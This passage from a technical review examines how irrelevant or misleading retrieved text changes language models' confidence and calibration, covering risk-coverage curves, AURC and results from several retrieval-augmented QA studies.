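An operator can't tell from an AUROC of 0.661 how many wrong answers will reach users. Suppose the staff can check 400 of every 1,000 answers, so the system releases the 600 with the highest confidence. The share of answers released, 60%, is the *coverage*, and the share of released answers that are wrong is the *selective risk*. The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage. The figures below are based on choosing at random among any answers tied at the cutoff.

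| Share of answers kept | Clean, A and B | Distractor, A | Distractor, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 15.4% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 15.0% | 19.4% |
| 100% | 18.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Area under the curve | 0.075 | 0.098 | 0.169 |

With a fixed threshold of 0.9, model A's error rate among released answers stayed at 5%, and the harm was extra checking. Here the amount of checking is fixed, so the harm is extra errors. To release 600 answers, the system has to include 120 with a confidence of 0.70, which doubles the error rate.

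The area under the curve averages the selective risk over every possible cut. If $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident answers, then, in the form Luo and colleagues give,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

Lower values are better. A confident error is included in nearly every $R_k$, so it counts for more than a less confident one. Luo and colleagues show that an error's weight is close to $-\ln(1-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the fraction of answers with lower confidence. An error ranked above 90% of the answers has a weight of about 2.3, compared with 0.7 for one in the middle.

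Jaeger and colleagues recommend this area as the main measure because it reflects both how many errors a system makes and how well confidence separates them from correct answers. A model can't improve its area by adding easy errors. Model A's area gets worse, rising from 0.075 to 0.098, although its AUROC improves. But the area alone doesn't show whether a worse result comes from lower accuracy or poorer ranking.

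*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) describes a partial remedy called the excess area, which is the area minus the lowest area possible with the same number of errors. In the invented data, the excess area is 0.058 in the clean condition, 0.067 for model A and 0.138 for model B. Accuracy still affects this measure, though. Ranking answers at random would give an excess area of 0.163 with 180 errors and 0.208 with 240, so model A's small increase doesn't mean that its ranking got worse.

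Ashukha and colleagues prefer to fix the number of rejected answers rather than the confidence threshold, because results at a fixed threshold depend on calibration. But if irrelevant text raises every confidence score by the same amount, the curve doesn't move. Detecting that change still requires counting high-confidence errors at a fixed threshold.

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025) report AUROC together with accuracy on all questions and on the least uncertain 80% and 90%, which is a convenient format. They also expect a model that receives only useless passages to be uncertain as well as wrong, which is model A's pattern. Computing the AUROC of induced errors would directly test that expectation.

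### A collapse in a retrieval system

The largest drop in AUROC that Julka reports comes from comparing two search policies, not prompts with and without irrelevant text. The system looks up facts in a knowledge graph, a network of named things and the relations between them. The adaptive policy falls back on ordinary text search when the graph is of little use. The strict policy turns off that fallback along with several other aids and often finds nothing, so it is closer to missing evidence than to irrelevant context.

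GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the clinical questions fell from 94.6% under one policy to 67.0% under the other, and the AUROC of the score based on differences between samples fell from 0.81 to 0.23. An AUROC of 0.23 means that the five samples usually agreed more closely on wrong answers than on right ones. On the 196 questions answered under both policies, the AUROC fell by 0.52, with a paired-bootstrap interval of 0.28 to 0.73.

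As with model B, one group of errors was responsible. In 48 of the 66 wrong answers under the strict policy, all five samples agreed and the search had found nothing, so the model had repeated the same answer from memory. On questions where the search found something, AUROC was 0.79. (This is not exactly the split used for model B, because it leaves out some right answers as well as wrong ones.)

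Keeping only the 80% of answers with the least variation cut the error rate from 5.4% to 2.2% under the adaptive policy. It did not help under the strict policy, where the error rate went from 33.0% to 33.8%.

Julka also asked the same model for the probability that each saved answer was correct. That score's AUROC was 0.65 under the adaptive policy and 0.89 under the strict one. It had become better at detecting errors while another confidence measure had stopped detecting them, so a drop in one score's AUROC is not enough to conclude that the model can no longer tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

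## What studies comparing the two conditions have found

Adding irrelevant text made models more confident in their answers in some studies and less confident in others. One study of medical questions found large changes in both directions. The studies measured confidence in different ways, added different kinds of text and used different baselines.

### Two irrelevant passages next to the right one

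The *NOVA* experiment comes closest to the design described in the earlier sections. Liu and colleagues gave two open 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a question with one passage that supported the right answer. They then asked the same question with that passage and two others that Gemini-2.5-Pro had written about unrelated topics. The models stated their confidence as a percentage. Three of the four data sets had 800 questions each, and Bamboogle had 150.

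The appendix gives separate results for prompts with the supporting passage first, second and third. Averaged over those positions and the four data sets, they are:

| Passages in the prompt | Llama, ECE | Llama, AUROC | DeepSeek, ECE | DeepSeek, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting passage alone | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| With two irrelevant passages | 0.163 | 0.549 | 0.121 | 0.606 |
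| With two same-topic passages | 0.142 | 0.580 | 0.131 | 0.598 |
| With two misleading passages | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

The Llama result is fairly convincing. Irrelevant passages made both measures worse on all four data sets, and AUROC ended up only slightly above chance.

The DeepSeek result is much weaker. Its ECE rose by only 0.013, and its whole drop in AUROC comes from Bamboogle, where AUROC fell from 0.750 to 0.559. On the other three data sets, AUROC barely changed on average. The paper gives Bamboogle a 95% margin of ±0.08, which is the widest possible margin for a percentage based on 150 questions (0.98/√150). But the margin for an AUROC would be about ±0.11 if 15 of the 150 answers were wrong.

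In the paper's main text, AUROC falls by 8.6% for Llama and 15.7% for DeepSeek, averaged over Bamboogle and a set of search questions called NQ. The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes, but they are presumably points, because the ECE figures in the same passage must be. The main text gives the rise in Llama's ECE from misleading passages as 31.6%, while in the appendix it goes from 0.105 to about 0.45 on those two data sets, a rise of 34 points but more than 300% in relative terms. The AUROC figures don't match the appendix, where the drop on the two data sets is about 13 points for Llama and 10 for DeepSeek, making Llama's the larger. The appendix is the safer source, since it lists every data set separately.

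Average stated confidence rose when the researchers added irrelevant or same-topic passages, and stayed about the same when they added misleading ones. The tables don't include accuracy, so they can't show how much of Llama's 0.07 increase in ECE came from higher confidence rather than lower accuracy.

The experiment also has no length-matched control. The second prompt was longer and had three passages instead of one, and either change could have affected confidence. Same-topic and irrelevant passages had similar effects, which suggests that the extra text may matter more than its subject. With irrelevant passages, Llama's ECE stayed between 0.162 and 0.164 regardless of the supporting passage's position.

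Irrelevant passages probably account for a small part of what goes wrong in real retrieval systems. When Liu and colleagues used passages from two ordinary search methods, Llama's average ECE was 0.41 and 0.42, far above 0.163. A likely reason is that the searches often failed to find any supporting passage.

### Unrelated documents before medical questions

An older study, *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found much larger effects. It tested nine models on 2,206 four-option medical exam questions from MedMCQA. The models answered without reasoning first, and confidence was the probability of the chosen option divided by the total probability of all four. In one condition, the prompt contained three documents that belonged to other questions.

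Here are the results for four of the models, first without documents and then with three unrelated documents before the question. The calibration error, in percentage points, is a variant of ECE with equal-count bins.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 51.5% → 51.8% | 0.62 → 0.90 | 0.51 → 0.80 | 5.6 → 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.5% → 45.7% | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.53 → 0.62 | 4.0 → 20.4 |
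| Llama-2-70B | 38.3% → 32.1% | 0.42 → 0.41 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 2.2 → 7.2 |
| PMC-LLaMA-13B | 38.1% → 27.0% | 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.53 → 0.31 | 15.7 → 4.4 |

Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, is the clearest real example of harm that accuracy doesn't reveal. Adding irrelevant context left its accuracy unchanged but raised its average confidence from about 0.57 to 0.85. (These averages weight the reported confidence on right and wrong answers by accuracy.) The higher average exceeds accuracy by 33 points, almost exactly the published calibration error, so nearly all of that error is overconfidence. Right answers still had about 0.10 more confidence than wrong ones on average. An operator who had set a confidence threshold using ordinary prompts would release many more wrong answers once prompts included irrelevant context.

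Qwen2.5-72B resembles model B in the invented data. It lost almost 15 points of accuracy while its average confidence rose from about 0.63 to 0.66. Most of the growth in its confidence gap therefore came from lower accuracy.

With the documents in the prompt, the calibration error of PMC-LLaMA, a model trained on medical texts, fell by more than two-thirds, but its answers were little better than guesses. Its accuracy was 27%, and random guessing would get 25% of these questions right. Its calibration error was low because its confidence was also low, at about 0.31, where the lowest possible confidence in a chosen option is 0.25.

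The authors summarise their results by saying that unrelated documents rarely raised confidence, and suggest that models can distinguish documents that bear on the answer from those that don't. "Rarely" is fair as a count of models. With the documents placed before the question, confidence in wrong answers rose by at least 0.03 in three of the nine models, changed by no more than 0.02 in five, and fell in PMC-LLaMA. But the summary fits Phi-3.5 badly, even though the authors single out Phi and the Qwen models as behaving ideally. Their reason is that Phi's confidence was even higher with a document that supported the answer, at 0.98 when its answer was right. Its confidence was still far higher with three unrelated documents than with none.

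The supporting documents also cast doubt on whether irrelevance caused these changes. With one supporting document and nothing else, Phi's confidence in its wrong answers was 0.84, and PMC-LLaMA's was 0.31. Both figures are close to those for unrelated documents. The two models may simply have been reacting to the presence of a document, one by becoming surer and the other by losing its preference among the options. (This comparison is rough, because Phi made far fewer errors when it had the supporting document.)

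### Two measures that suggest lower confidence

The entropy score that Lee and colleagues used rose as they added same-topic distractors, which suggests lower confidence. But the score depends on an answer's ten most uncertain tokens, so it can also rise just because the answer is longer. If every token's entropy comes from the same exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1, the ten highest values average about 0.56 in an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.62 in one of 2,000, even though the average token is equally uncertain in both. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning was longer when distractors resembled the question more closely, so length could explain part of the rise in entropy.

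Entropy over a whole output also differs from confidence in the final answer. A model could be uncertain about which passage to discuss first, or whether to begin a sentence with "So" or "Thus", and still state its conclusion with 99% confidence. Rising entropy is therefore compatible with the higher stated confidence in *NOVA*.

The second measure comes from *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for systems that search for documents before answering. *URAG* turns all the tasks into multiple-choice questions and uses *conformal prediction*, which gives a list of plausible options instead of a single answer. Longer lists mean more uncertainty. The method uses separate calibration questions to set a threshold so that the lists contain the right option at a chosen rate, here about 90%.

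To test the effect of irrelevant text, one study added ten random documents to the ten that each system had retrieved. The added documents made little difference on ODEX, a set of programming questions. Most systems became less accurate and their lists grew longer on questions about a large code repository (LCA) and on checking facts in conversations (DialFact).

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that irrelevant documents do less harm when the model already knows the answers. Without any documents, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 88% right on ODEX, 21% on LCA and 47% on DialFact. With documents from a simple search, it got 86%, 76% and 72%. The search hadn't helped on ODEX, so adding irrelevant documents to its results could do little damage. The random documents for LCA probably came from the same repository as the useful ones, so they may also have been harder to ignore than text on an unrelated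 subject.

A list can get longer even if the model's probabilities don't change. Suppose a model always assigns 0.91 to its top option and 0.03 to each of three others. If the top option is right 92% of the time, a list containing only that option meets a 90% target. If irrelevant text then lowers accuracy to 80% without changing the probabilities, the list needs more options to meet the target. The other three are tied, so a new threshold has to include them all, and the list grows from one option to four. Measured by list length, the model has become much less certain, but an operator reading its probabilities would still see 0.91, now on more than twice as many wrong answers.

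### A shift towards "no"

The shift in "yes" and "no" margins that Wang and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5-7B also appeared in other models that read images. Their fitted lines for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL-2B on four benchmarks have slopes from 0.48 to 0.62 and negative intercepts, and account for 74% to 90% of the variation in the margins.

For Qwen2-VL-2B on questions about whether an object is in a picture, the line is

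$$m_c \approx 0.56\,m_0 - 1.58$$

A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a margin of 2.20 in either direction. On this line, a "no" reaches that level with the passage if its margin without the passage was at least 1.10 in size, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.75. Adding the passage therefore moves every "no" with a confidence between 0.75 and 0.90 across a threshold of 0.9. The wrong ones become high-confidence errors, although the answer does not change.

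A "yes" needs a clean margin of about 6.7 (a confidence of 0.999) to stay above the threshold. As with LLaVA, the line predicts no high-confidence induced errors, because an answer that changes from "yes" to "no" can have a confidence of at most 0.83. Average confidence could rise or fall, depending on how many answers were "no" to begin with.

The way the prompt introduced the passage had an even larger effect on some models. One version added a line before the passage describing it as possibly related to the image. On the MME benchmark, Qwen2-VL-7B changed 4.3% of its answers without this line and 42.0% with it. For InternVL3, another of the four models, the share rose only from 7.8% to 7.9%. Retrieval systems often introduce search results with a similar line, so tests that leave it out could understate the problem.

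### Why the results disagree

There are three obvious explanations: the studies used different confidence signals, different kinds of text or different baselines. The table lists the set-ups.

| Study | Baseline | Added text | Signal | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (*NOVA*) | One supporting passage | Two irrelevant passages | Stated percentage | Rose |
| *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* | Question alone | Three unrelated documents | Probability of the chosen option | Varied by model |
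| Lee and colleagues | No distractors | Up to ten same-topic texts | Entropy of the output | Fell |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Ten retrieved documents | Ten random documents | Length of the option list | Fell on two of three sets |
| Wang and colleagues | Image and question | One unrelated passage | Margin between "yes" and "no" | Varied by answer |

The choice of signal matters. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B appear in three of these studies, and they looked surer in one, less sure in another and unchanged in the third, though the questions differed. Stated confidence rose in *NOVA*, option lists mostly grew longer in *URAG*, and the probability of the chosen option on wrong medical answers stayed at 0.27 in the third study. The model got only 22% of the medical questions right without documents, so its confidence had little room to fall.

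A better test is to keep the baseline and the kind of added text the same and change how confidence is measured. The medical study also compared one supporting document with the same document plus two unrelated ones, which is almost the same comparison as in *NOVA*, but it used option probabilities instead of stated percentages. With the documents before the question, calibration error changed by less than three points in eight of the nine models, and Phi's confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.84 to 0.82. In *NOVA*, Llama's ECE rose by seven points. The models and questions also differ, so the confidence measure may not explain the whole difference, but the comparison suggests that irrelevant text may inflate stated confidence more easily than option probabilities.

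Meditron, a medical model, was the exception among the nine. Its calibration error fell by ten points, but only because it had been underconfident and its accuracy dropped from 67.7% to 54.0%.

Stated confidence can also leave out information that the model has. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu and colleagues tried to predict whether a model's answers to trivia questions were right when the questions came with no added text. For LLaMA-2-13B, always predicting "right" would have been 59.1% accurate. Predictions based on the model's stated confidence were 59.9% accurate, while those from a classifier using its internal activity were 77.9% accurate. So if irrelevant text causes an error without lowering stated confidence, some other signal might still reveal the error.

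Differences in signal can't explain every disagreement, however. Results for Phi-3.5 and PMC-LLaMA moved in opposite directions with the same signal, questions, documents and baseline, so that difference must come from the models.

The kind of text added does not explain well whether confidence rises or falls. Lee and colleagues found signs of lower confidence with same-topic text, but in *NOVA* both same-topic and irrelevant passages raised stated confidence. The kind of text does affect how far scores fall. In Lee and colleagues' tests, random documents lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score over eleven tasks from 77.8 to 70.8, while distractors written to resemble the question lowered it to 48.0.

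Misleading text usually does much more harm than irrelevant text. *LLM Microscope* tested six models with documents taken from other questions and with documents edited to support a wrong answer. The irrelevant documents lowered accuracy by 2 to 15 percentage points, and the misleading ones by 13 to 35. Only the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, did about equally badly with both, falling from 43.5% to 29.3% with irrelevant documents and 30.1% with misleading ones.

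For confidence, the difference between the two conditions depends on the measure. In *NOVA*, misleading passages raised Llama's calibration error (ECE) by 0.40, almost six times as much as irrelevant ones did. The difference was smaller for AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Misleading passages lowered it by 0.18, and irrelevant ones by 0.13.

The choice of baseline can determine whether irrelevant documents appear to raise or lower confidence. Phi-3.5's confidence in its correct answers was 0.62 with no documents, 0.90 with three unrelated ones and 0.98 with a supporting one. The unrelated documents therefore made it much more confident than it was with no documents, but less confident than it was with a supporting one. A summary that reports only one of these comparisons can mislead readers.

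AUROC in *NOVA* shows a similar pattern. Llama's AUROC was 0.684 with the supporting passage alone and 0.549 when two irrelevant passages were added. It was highest, at 0.738, when the prompt contained only irrelevant passages, although ECE was worse in that condition, at 0.273. A plausible reason for the higher AUROC is that without the supporting passage, the model made many errors with low confidence, and these are easy to detect.

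The choice of baseline therefore explains most of the apparent contradictions within studies, and the choice of confidence signal probably explains much of the difference between studies. The remaining variation reflects real differences between models. Phi-3.5 and PMC-LLaMA, for example, differ enough that a single average for the effect of irrelevant text on confidence would be inaccurate for both.

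### Attempts to correct the confidence

Some of these studies also tried to repair the damage. Wang and colleagues fitted their line on one part of a benchmark and reversed it on the rest:

$$m_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{m_c - b}{a}$$

Here $a$ is the slope and $b$ the intercept. With a passage introduced as possibly related to the image, LLaVA's accuracy on the object questions fell from 86.1% to 78.0%, and the correction brought it back to 84.6%. A line fitted on those questions also raised accuracy on MME from 68.5% to 76.6%, compared with 78.7% without the passage. That is a good result for a correction with only two fitted numbers, but to use it, an operator has to know which prompts contain irrelevant text and have access to the model's probabilities.

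Liu and colleagues trained each *NOVA* model on 1,945 examples in which the model first judged whether each passage was useful. In tests that mixed several kinds of unhelpful passage, Llama's average ECE fell from 0.411 to 0.266 and its AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.751, but its accuracy fell by about five points.

Most of that improvement probably came from reducing problems other than irrelevant context. The researchers split the questions into three groups and replaced the original model's answers with the trained model's in one group at a time. ECE fell to 0.377 when they replaced answers to questions with exactly one highly relevant passage, the group closest to irrelevant context. It fell to 0.336 for questions with several relevant passages, which can conflict, and to 0.347 for questions with none. The groups may differ in size, so this breakdown is rough.

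*CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) uses distraction to find out which answers deserve less confidence. Its method is for tasks where the model picks from a fixed set of labels. It asks the model the question once normally, then several more times with a distractor that suggests a label other than its first answer, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer. These distractors are misleading rather than irrelevant, because they favour a particular wrong answer whenever the model's first answer is right.

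Let $p$ be the confidence in the first answer, and $p_j$ the confidence in the answer given with distractor $j$, out of $k$ distractors. The method calculates

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\,:\,\text{answer changed}} p_j, \qquad \delta = \left|\,p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j\right|, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the first answer has a confidence of 0.95. With one distractor the model switches to another label at 0.80, and with a second it keeps its answer at 0.90. Then $\mu$ is 0.40, $\delta$ is 0.10 and $\lambda$ is about 6. If the model had kept its answer both times with an average confidence of 0.93, $\lambda$ would be about 50. The method rescales $\lambda$ and converts it into a factor between 0 and 1, using a curve fitted on a small set of labelled questions, and multiplies the original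 confidence by that factor.

Across seven benchmarks and six models, the method lowered average expected calibration error (ECE) from 23% to 7%. Answers that rarely changed under distraction were often more than 80% accurate, and accuracy fell sharply as answers became less stable. The method multiplies confidence by a factor of at most 1, so it can lower confidence but never raise it, which suits overconfident models.

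Taken literally, the formula has a weakness in the case that matters most here. If the model switches to a wrong label every time and reports 0.95 confidence each time, then $\mu$ is 0.95 but $\delta$ is 0. Dividing 0.05 by a tiny $\epsilon$ gives an enormous $\lambda$, so the method would rate this answer as more reliable than the stable one. A $\delta$ of exactly 0 could be fairly common because stated confidence clusters on a few numbers. An implementation could avoid this problem by setting a sensible minimum for $\delta$.

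It is also unclear whether irrelevant text would work as a probe. Jawad and Caragea say that any structured change to the prompt works if it produces a measurable change in behaviour. Random words would avoid pushing the model towards a particular wrong answer, but they would probably change fewer answers. The method might therefore need many more runs to get a useful signal.

### Which models the results cover

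The models used to measure confidence with irrelevant text were released between 2023 and 2025, and most are small. The controlled comparison in *NOVA* covers two models with 8 billion parameters, and *URAG* relies mainly on one of the same size. The medical study includes models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they range from the Llama 2 to the Qwen2.5 generation and answered without reasoning.

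There is less evidence on reasoning models. It includes *NOVA*'s results for its DeepSeek model, Lee and colleagues' entropy scores, and the rise in stated confidence that Rodionov and colleagues found in Qwen3-32B. Lee and colleagues also tested larger reasoning models from 2025, including Gemini-2.5-Pro and gpt-oss-120b, but their main results for these models are accuracy scores.

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence for gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.5. Phi-3.5's results show that confidence can change a lot even when accuracy changes little.
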